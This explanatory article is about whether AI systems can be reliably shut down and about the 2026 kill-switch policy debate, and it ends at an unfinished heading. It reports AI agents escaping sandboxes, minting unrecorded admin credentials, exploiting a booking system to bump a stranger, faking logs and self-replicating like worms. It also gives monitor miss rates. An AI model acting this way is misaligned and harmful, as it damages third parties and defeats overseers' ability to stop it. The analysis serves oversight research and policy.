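# The AI kill switch debate: whether AI systems can be reliably shut down, and the case for disclosure rules

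## What is an AI kill switch, and why is it being argued over?

An AI kill switch is any means of quickly stopping an AI system in an emergency. Proposals for one usually involve several measures rather than a single button. These measures include closing a customer's account, cutting a network connection or giving a regulator the power to order either. In 2026, members of the US Congress, the governor of California and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, called for some form of kill switch. Critics replied that no single switch exists for software spread across many machines and owners. Some people want a disclosure rule, either instead of a kill switch or alongside one, that would legally require developers to reveal how they build, test or operate their models.

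A shutdown mechanism is used after something has gone wrong, while a disclosure rule applies beforehand. Disclosure stops nothing by itself, but anyone who has to order a shutdown will need to have been told what is running and where. How much to rely on either remedy depends on whether people can reliably shut an AI system down at all.

### The parts of a hosted agent

Suppose an insurance company hires an AI system from a developer to clean up its servers one at a time. The work includes patching old software, deleting duplicate files, and sorting out user accounts whose purpose nobody remembers.

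The developer sells the use of a model, a program that takes in text, images or computer code and produces more of the same. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs are good enough. The file that holds the weights is for practical purposes the model, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run it. Engineers call running a trained model inference. For the most capable models, inference takes racks of specialised chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a third company that rents out the machines.

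The insurer never receives the weights. Its software sends requests over the internet to the developer's programming interface (the API, a set of commands by which one program can use another) and gets text back. Text can't delete files by itself, so a second program, which in this example runs on the insurer's side, carries out the instructions in the text. It returns the results to the model, which then produces the next instruction. One round lists the files in a folder, the next picks out the duplicates, and the next removes them. A system that takes actions like this over many steps is called an agent. A person may check each step or only look at a log later.

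If the agent starts deleting the backups, the developer can refuse further requests from that account, and the agent stops because no new instructions arrive. The insurer can end the program that carries out the instructions, or cancel the password it uses. The owner of the data centre could cut the power, but that would also stop everyone else's work on the same chips. Any of these would stop the agent, so a simple kill switch already exists for a hosted agent with an attentive customer.

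This case is easy because the weights are closed, meaning that the developer doesn't share them. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download these open-weight models. If the insurer had run one on its own hardware, the developer would have no requests to refuse and probably wouldn't know that the copy existed. The insurer could still shut the model down. A fraudster running the same model on rented machines could too, but would have no reason to.

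### What an emergency stop takes for granted

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the emergency stops that heavy industry has long used. It defines an emergency shutdown system as one that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Its example is the safety instrumented system used in refineries and chemical plants. Sensors measure conditions such as the pressure in a vessel, and a controller, separate from the one that runs the plant day to day, compares each reading with a limit. If a reading passes the limit, the controller automatically closes valves and stops pumps.

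In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a factory's kill switch as "one big switch, and it shuts off all the machines". For AI, he says, the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

The factory switch takes three things for granted, namely a known machine, a known owner and a safe stopped state.

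Refinery machinery is easy to find, since each valve sits on a particular pipe and appears on the site drawings. An AI system need not have a fixed location, because its weights are a file that can be copied, and the program that carries out an agent's instructions can run on almost any computer. Misbehaviour is also harder to measure than pressure in a pipe. Developers rely on automated monitors that flag suspicious activity, but these miss a good deal and are less reliable than a pressure sensor has to be. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring of the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. These attacks were purpose-built, so the figures probably don't carry over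 to everyday misbehaviour.

The next difficulty is that the parts of an AI system can have different owners. One company typically owns the chemical reactor, the valve and the button. In the insurer's case, the model belongs to the developer, the chips to a data-centre company and the servers to the insurer, which may well rent some of those too. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control over a given point of shutdown the "intervention owner", who may not be the developer. They list what the person ordering a shutdown would need to work out, most of which a chemical plant's engineers settle before the plant opens: where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked.

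Stopping a system can also be unsafe. Engineers choose in advance which way a valve will move when the power fails, so that "off" is also "safe". Some machines, such as an aircraft engine at cruising height, have no safe "off" state. An AI agent halfway through moving a database may not have one either, since stopping it would leave records in two places and complete in neither. The risk grows with the number of users. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and advised organisations to plan for it. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Degrading a system here means removing some of its abilities while leaving part of it running, which is probably better than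 a full stop when a database is half-moved.

A kill switch for AI is ordinary engineering when the machine and its owner are known and the machine can be stopped safely. The argument in 2026 was mostly about cases where people doubted one of these three conditions.

### How the debate ran in 2026

On 15 April 2026, Fox Business aired an interview in which President Trump, asked whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, answered that "there should be". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, responded the next day with *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), which placed his answer in the context of alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking. "Support" may overstate his three-word answer, because the question offered safeguards as an alternative to a kill switch.

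In the week of 20 July, it emerged that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was testing it, and hacked a technology start-up. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. On 29 July, the Washington Examiner published an op-ed opposing it, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

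In September the subject reached people who do not follow technology policy. In the second week of the month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Over the following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", which called for slower progress. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him. By Monday 14 September Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, had told the BBC that a kill switch for dangerous AI might have to become mandatory, and that an outside party should be able to verify it. De Backer (2026) reports the verification condition in a newsletter essay, *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, and also notes that Amodei wanted a slowdown that did not sacrifice commercial advantage.

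The British and US governments rejected the idea of a kill switch almost at once. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the British decision on 14 September. The quotation in the title goes on to say that the systems are "created in the US", so the reasoning seems to be that a switch in Britain would not reach them. By then, Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. According to De Backer, he compared them to what he calls the global warming scam and described a conspiracy against AI and data centres that benefits only China.

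In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that, among other things, aims to advance the creation of a kill switch. Five days later he named experts to work on it. Also on 18 September, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published a case against mandates. *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) argues that letting governments order AI services shut down is not a straightforward answer to rogue agents, though it may look like one.

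By mid-October Anthropic was showing federal lawmakers a draft bill. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's summary of it, which says the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Merchant thinks the draft is a bad joke, but he allows that, on the most generous reading, people with genuine concerns about their own technology want the government to be able to intervene in the worst cases. As of 20 October the United States had no national regulation that included a kill switch.

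Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, finds that safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI for at least one month a year since the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on giant AI experiments. That is a fair reason to discount some of the alarm. The 2026 debate differed from earlier ones in that it followed a break-in, a bill was in committee, and Amodei called for slower progress with Altman's support.

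### What the word "switch" leaves out

The most direct criticism of the phrase "kill switch" came in October from Trent Wintermeier of the University of Texas at Austin. In *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, first published by The Conversation, Wintermeier (2026) grants that it is attractive to imagine somebody switching off a dangerous model and putting humans back in control. But he argues that this picture accounts for neither the technology nor the people.

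Wintermeier draws on Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research Institute, to argue that today's advanced models depend on a complex infrastructure of distributed technologies, and that no one switch controls all of it. He also argues that the kill switch metaphor obscures the human decisions involved in overseeing a model and in taking responsibility for one that gets out of control. In the insurer's case, "flip the switch" doesn't help decide whether the developer or the insurer should act. It also makes it easy to forget that someone gave the agent a password that could delete backups, and that someone (perhaps the same person) was supposed to be reading the log.

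There is some evidence that metaphors have a little power over policy. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes how such comparisons affect technology at every stage from invention to the courtroom. It cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority of the "virus" group still chose law enforcement, but by a smaller margin. So a metaphor can shift opinion without deciding it, which is a weaker claim than Sinha's that the usual terms for AI "actively distort our cognitive understanding".

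People who want kill switches also say they don't mean a single switch. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues for building one and describes it as "less a physical 'switch' and more a set of safety procedures and protocols" for quickly shutting down both the development and the use of advanced systems. The group complains that an engineer who sees the company's AI helping criminals, or doing things nobody intended, has no easy way to shut it down. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca. "Branding is hard," he said, explaining that an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. He wants the world to have the technical, institutional and legal means to stop advancing the most capable AI, in case governments ever agree to do so. The House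 bill also describes more than a single off-switch, since its wording includes "throttle" and "suspend".

The technological half of Wintermeier's argument is therefore a weaker criticism of the proposals than his title suggests, but it works better as a criticism of how people talk about kill switches. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product named "Agent Kill Switch", which according to Axios targets the resources that agents depend on. Nitzberg suggests a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving an authorised message. ControlAI uses the term for an emergency plan covering a whole industry. A voter who hears that a company "has a kill switch" cannot tell which of these it has.

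The half about human decisions holds up well. Three months after the House bill appeared, Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Those gaps would exist no matter how widely the chips were spread.

### Three questions under one name

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the term "kill switch" is used for three different questions: whether people can stop an AI system, whether they will, and whether the system will let them.

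Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that shutting down an AI system locally is "probably technically trivial", since "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, but he called a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". Baker finds the idea of a single switch "reductive", but may not disagree with Vermeer. Vermeer's easy case is a system whose location the defenders know, while Baker is talking about a web of connected technologies with no single location.

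Vermeer is more pessimistic about whether people would use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because he said the incentives are "just not aligned" with using it. Shutting a system down costs money and helps competitors. Nitzberg adds that the people in charge might have to decide before they have all the facts. The insurer's night manager is in that position, watching an agent delete files that could be backups or duplicates. So is the developer, who would be cutting off a paying customer on a guess. De Backer goes furthest, writing under his title: "The kill switch exists. Nobody in AI will ever feel obliged to use it." His prediction is too strong, and his first sentence is true only of hosted systems. But he does point to a limit in what Clark asked for, because it is much harder for an outside party to verify that a company would use a switch when needed than to verify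 that the switch works. This is one reason some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown.

Researchers took up the last of these three questions first. In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield (2023) recalled that people used to dismiss AI safety by saying that an off switch already existed, because anyone could unplug machines that started doing things wrong. Technical researchers had answered that argument in 2017 by working through the obstacles to turning a machine off. Hadfield wrote about governance, the rules and institutions that an off switch would need, and treated it as separate from the technical problem. The House bill covers both, since its sponsors justify it partly by saying that AI systems "can go rogue" and may resist human intervention.

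An AI agent could get past an attempted shutdown using only the access its job requires. The insurer's agent has administrator rights because it needs them to close old accounts, and the same rights allow it to open new ones. If for any reason it opened one before the night manager cancelled its password, the cancellation would not stop it. The developer could still refuse the agent's requests, if someone called the developer in time. The Washington Examiner op-ed opens with a more dramatic scenario, in which an AI has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The op-ed attributes the bill to science fiction of this sort, which may be a fair criticism of scenarios that extreme.

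## Where can an AI system be stopped?

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the chips and buildings an AI system needs up to the software and communications links it acts through. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data-centre owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broad actions interrupt more unrelated work, so it makes sense to start close to the user and move towards the power supply only if gentler measures fail.

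### Accounts and agent software

The least disruptive measure is for the developer to refuse requests from one account. The refusal takes effect at the agent's next request, usually within seconds, without affecting other customers. It works well only when the developer can tell which customers to refuse. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality at scale, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

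Whoever runs an agent, such as the insurer in the earlier example, can also shut down the program that carries out the model's instructions, which engineers call a harness. This stops the agent's actions at once and leaves the model available to everyone else, so it suits an agent that has gone wrong in ordinary use. MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch" works at this level. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

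A security team can block only the credentials it knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, gives this as the reason blocking them might fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such a case, in which an internal OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. A team that blocked only the credentials on its existing list would have missed the new one.

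### Servers, cloud providers and networks

If the fault is in the model rather than in one customer's use of it, the developer can shut down the inference servers, which cuts off every customer of that model, probably within minutes. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, called this cutoff technically trivial. According to Hall, cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough. Shutting down these servers doesn't stop copies on machines the developer doesn't control.

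Restarting servers can be harder than stopping them. OpenAI once accidentally cut off some of its servers when a fault removed the network routes from machines holding its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Its engineers had no emergency tool for quickly restoring the connection, so they had to reinstall the software on many machines. A company that builds a way to disconnect its servers quickly should at the same time build a way to reconnect them.

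Cloud providers, which rent out the machines, can suspend a customer or cut off its access to chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and lists this one among those that work today, since providers already do it. The customer loses everything it runs on that provider's machines, which may include a website or a payroll system. This measure suits cases where a criminal is running an open-weight model on rented machines.

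The provider has to find the right customer. Its billing records show which chips an account uses and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Recognising training also isn't enough to recognise fraud. A customer who gets caught can move to a provider in another country.

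A data centre's operator can shut down the whole facility, which would cut off every tenant in it. Colgan and colleagues worry that the operator might be unwilling or out of reach. A court order would compel an unwilling operator to act, but it would take time.

Cutting the network connection stops the machines from reaching anyone, though they keep computing. This suits an attack in progress from a known place. A company can block traffic at its own firewall in seconds. Officials who need outsiders to do it take longer, because they must reach the firms that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet and the operator of the building. If they miss one path, the system stays online. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal powers for such an order to be ill-suited, untested or both.

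### Chips and electricity

An operator can disconnect a single chip today. Each running copy of a large model usually uses several chips, so disconnecting one will often halt that copy without affecting neighbouring servers. The operator has to know which chip to disconnect and be willing to do it. Most proposals for chip-level kill switches try to remove the need for the operator's help by building in a control that someone else can use remotely.

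Electricity comes last because cutting it is the least precise and most expensive measure. The utility or grid operator would have to cut power to the whole building. Even then the AI might keep running, since data centres have backup power on site. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backup to a court order.

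A sudden disconnection can also hurt people outside the building. C3, a conservative climate group, cites a Reuters account of an incident in which equipment disconnected to protect itself from voltage fluctuations, leaving a huge surge of unused electricity on the grid. The grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy had to cut power plant output to avoid risking cascading blackouts.

Colgan and colleagues still describe a case where somebody might want to cut the power. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, while sending the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. By the time anyone notices, it has created credentials that nobody has on record.

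The false logs in this example would keep people from stopping the system at any level, so the levels would not fail independently. If five levels each failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would deliberately try to cause several failures at once. Extra levels would then help much less than that figure suggests, unless somebody outside the system's reach is watching.

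### A fraudster and an escaped agent

To stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering internet addresses, restricting access to the programming interface, blocking harnesses or disconnecting chips. If a fraudster paid for a hosted model with a stolen card and used an agent to email pensioners, the developer would probably start by closing the account. The fraudster may open another, which the developer may also have to close, but each closure stops the agent and barely affects other customers. A single company can see the requests, control the shutdown mechanism and check that it worked.

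Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has left its test environment unnoticed would require several broader measures and more coordination. OpenAI's agents came close to this scenario in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents in sandboxes, some without internet access, but it let models reach an internal service for installing software. According to Axios, the agents were trying to complete tests of hacking skill and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

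OpenAI was running the models itself, so there was no customer account to close. Ending the test would have stopped the agents' next actions, but the credentials they had reached would still have worked for anyone holding a copy. A full response therefore also required replacing those credentials and closing the route to the internet, while Hugging Face had to shut the intruder out. These steps could begin only once someone had noticed the problem. OpenAI has since said that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

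Better monitoring helped staff notice the next incident but didn't help them stop it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. About 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, an alert went off, and within another three minutes an employee had confirmed seeing it. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, and staff had to end the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

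Ten days earlier, Axios had described OpenAI's rule that responders to such alerts pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. By that standard, the stop came about two hours late. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, its second training pause after an escape.

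Vermeer's claim still holds, since OpenAI controlled the run and ended it. But "trivial" describes only the last step, and whatever came before it probably took most of the two and a half hours.

### A chip that needs a message every minute

Nitzberg suggested to Hall a way to shut down an AI system without relying on its operator. Each data-centre chip would have to receive a message from "the authorities" every minute, called a keep-alive signal, and would stop working if it didn't. The authorities could then shut a system down by no longer sending the signal.

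Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that sending an "off" command would be unreliable because the chips may be in unknown places, shielded from signals and disconnected from the internet. Anyone who wanted to ignore the command could unplug the network. A chip that needs a keep-alive signal to run would stop if the network were unplugged.

Petrie's version uses longer-lasting permissions than Nitzberg's. A small circuit in the chip, called a "security block", generates a long random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, called a licence. The block checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds to a stored allowance. Each operation the block permits uses up one unit. When the allowance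 reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as addition or routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

Each request contains a different random number, so nobody can record an old licence and reuse it. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a thief can't unplug a chip and keep using its licence elsewhere.

A single circuit of this kind would be an obvious target for someone with the right laboratory tools, so Petrie proposes scattering thousands of them across the chip, each guarding a different part of its work. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need fewer than 400 million. That is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without breaking the surrounding circuitry.

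### One minute or one day

The designers of a shutdown scheme must choose a grace period, which is how long a chip keeps running after a message fails to arrive. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal and no grace period, a rogue system stops within a minute if the authority goes silent on purpose. But a broken server also stops the chips. Every chip is due a message within any given minute, so a one-minute fault at the issuing authority stops every chip in the scheme. A ten-second fault would stop about a sixth of them if the due times were evenly spread. Even a service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year.

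Adding a 24-hour grace period would give the authority's engineers a day to repair a fault before any chip stops, but a rogue system could also keep running for that day. OpenAI's slow manual stop in September took about a tenth of that time.

More generally, if messages come every T minutes and the grace period is G minutes, all the chips keep running through any fault shorter than G, but a rogue system can run for up to T + G after the authority decides to stop it. Lengthening the grace period to protect against accidents therefore gives a rogue system equally more time to run. The authority could issue messages from several independent sites, which would make long faults rarer and a short grace period less dangerous. It could also use faster software measures in emergencies and keep the chip signal in reserve.

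Petrie favours licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection or even carry new licences to a data centre on a storage device. That is sensible for stolen chips, which become useless to the thief within days, but much less useful against an agent that is already breaking into hospitals.

In Petrie's design, each licence is issued for one block's random number, so the authority could refuse licences to one data centre and keep supplying the rest. It would have to know which chips the rogue system was using, and everything else running on those chips would stop too. Petrie suggests that later versions might license particular models or workloads instead.

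### How far the chip proposals have got

The idea predates the 2026 argument. In February 2024 researchers led from the University of Cambridge proposed that a small processor on each chip hold a digital certificate, which a regulator would renew periodically. Slashdot's *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches* reproduces a news report on the paper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which keys act as temporary passwords, each unlocking a fixed amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "pause button" that would let governments halt large training runs on chips they had already allowed companies to sell.

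A chip could slow down instead of shutting off when its licence expires. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months.

Ansari classes off-switches built into chips as needing research and development, meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, a project that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Older chips without the controls would presumably still be running. Some of the parts already exist. The H100 chip, for example, can check that its own basic software is genuine and prove this to an outside computer.

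Congress has concentrated on locating AI chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to prevent chip smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year of enactment, to show whether someone had illegally diverted them. Periodic inspections or signals that reveal a chip's location could satisfy this requirement. In November negotiators were still considering the bill for the annual defence act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

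The location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

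In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its member Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. As a cosponsor, Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible, but the location method is simple enough that his account is believable.

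Tracking a chip doesn't switch it off, but the bill would provide the location information needed to carry out a shutdown order. Without it, officials couldn't withhold a licence from the right machines or send anyone to unplug them.

### Is the switch itself a weakness?

Nvidia publicly objects to kill switches rather than to tracking. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a kill switch in its chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who hacked the switch could turn off other people's computers, and Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in data centres. The company compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

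It also recalls the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a backdoor for officials that the US government introduced in 1993. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its existence made users trust their systems less. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* (Castro, 2024) adds that buyers at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computers at will. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips to those buyers, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. The Cambridge-led researchers who proposed the licences had also warned that a badly built one could become a target for criminals.

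Part of Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to the current designs. Nvidia objects to secret back doors and "single points of failure", but Petrie's design is published and would spread the control over thousands of circuits. The chip would hold only the public key, which can check a licence but can't create one, so taking the chip apart wouldn't reveal the key needed to create licences.

The single point of failure moves to the authority that issues the licences. Anyone who stole its secret keys could license any chip indefinitely, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

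Joint signing protects better against theft than against sabotage. If any three of five keyholders can issue a licence, a thief needs three keys and a saboteur has to disable three keyholders. If all five must sign, the thief needs five keys, but the saboteur has to disable only one keyholder. If the keyholders were governments and all had to sign, any one of them could stop every chip in the scheme by refusing. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is a related political one, that many states would not accept chips that a foreign authority could turn off.

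## Why might no single switch reach a distributed AI system?

Each stopping point described so far works only on the machines its owner controls. A distributed AI system has copies, parts or effects on machines with different owners, so stopping it on one owner's machines can leave the rest running.

### From one operator to many owners

Hussein Abbass, a computer science professor at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, sorts AI systems into three levels of complexity (AFP, *Debate over potential dangers*, RTL Today, 2026). At the lowest level, one operator has complete control of a centralised system, and an emergency shutdown is "theoretically and practically possible". At the two higher levels, which are decentralised, people have given AI programs permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything is much harder.

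The insurer's case gives a rough idea of what shutdown means at each of Abbass's levels, though he may draw the line between the two higher ones elsewhere. If the insurer used the model only to answer questions, the developer could turn off its servers and there would be nothing to clean up. Once the agent can change files and accounts, somebody at the insurer also has to withdraw its permissions and find out what it changed. If brokers, repair garages and a backup company have all let the agent into their own systems, each of them would have to shut it out separately, and the insurer couldn't force them to.

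Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French research centre CNRS, told AFP that you can shut down a specific system if you control the machines and services it depends on. That control can be missing for several separate reasons, and fixing one often does nothing about the others.

### What a developer can't take back

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car. The carmaker knows roughly who bought the car, and the owners want it fixed, but the developer has no list of who has the weights. Deleting the download page leaves the copies on other people's disks working, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Most companies using the model would probably stop if the developer warned them of a serious fault, but someone using it for fraud would not.

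Many hosts can also offer the same model. Companies download open weights and sell access to them. If one host cuts off a customer, the customer can sign up with another and change an address in its software. A closed model may also run in several data centres, but its developer can order all of them to stop.

Smaller models can run on a single home or office computer, so no cloud provider has a billing record for them. Usually only the user could stop such an agent, and the user may not know that anything is wrong. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one user cancel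 another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The stranger might have noticed the lost place but would have had no reason to suspect an agent, and the man was getting what he had asked for.

Tasks that an agent has set up can continue after the agent is shut down. Suppose the insurer's agent had set a server to delete old files at two o'clock every morning. The server runs that job without the model, so the files would still be deleted even if the insurer switched off every copy of the model. Kelly makes the general point in *AI Agent Kill Switches* that stopping an agent's loop does not revoke its credentials, disable its tools or stop any further agents it has started. Kelly also cites a survey in which only 5% of security leaders felt confident that they could contain a compromised AI agent. That figure deserves some suspicion, because Kelly writes for a software vendor's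 blog and the survey's co-publisher is also a vendor, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

### Copies that make more copies

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, gave AFP the example of a computer worm, a harmful program that copies itself from machine to machine. If somebody used AI to spread one, he said, people would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

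Papernot had helped build such a worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 trials of it, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. It used an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics chip, and it ran the model on the chips of machines it had taken over. There was therefore no customer account to close, and removing any one machine would not have stopped the worm on the others.

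Older worms came with a fixed list of software flaws to exploit, so people could stop them by fixing those flaws. This one worked out a new attack for each machine. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the trial network with common weaknesses, and nobody was defending it. They had also chosen not to give the worm any means of hiding.

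Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can copy itself without a purpose-built worm. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from the nonprofit Palisade Research, they told models to break into another machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, because they had no access to their own. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts.

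Success rates had risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and GPT-5, released that August, never succeeded. Earlier research had mostly tested easier versions of the task. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which an open model copied itself 70% of the time after the researchers had given it access to the target machine. They also cite RepliBench, which tests the skills involved separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, but the benchmark did not require it to combine them.

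In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The researchers ended the run after 2 hours and 41 minutes. OpenAI took almost as long in September to stop one agent it had already been warned about. Each target machine had an easily exploited flaw and no other defences, so copying would probably be slower at a well-run company. But many machines on the internet are badly run, and Air and colleagues write that "every copy must be disabled", which includes copies in countries that won't help.

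These experiments tested whether models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would do so to avoid being switched off.

### How fast would defenders have to work?

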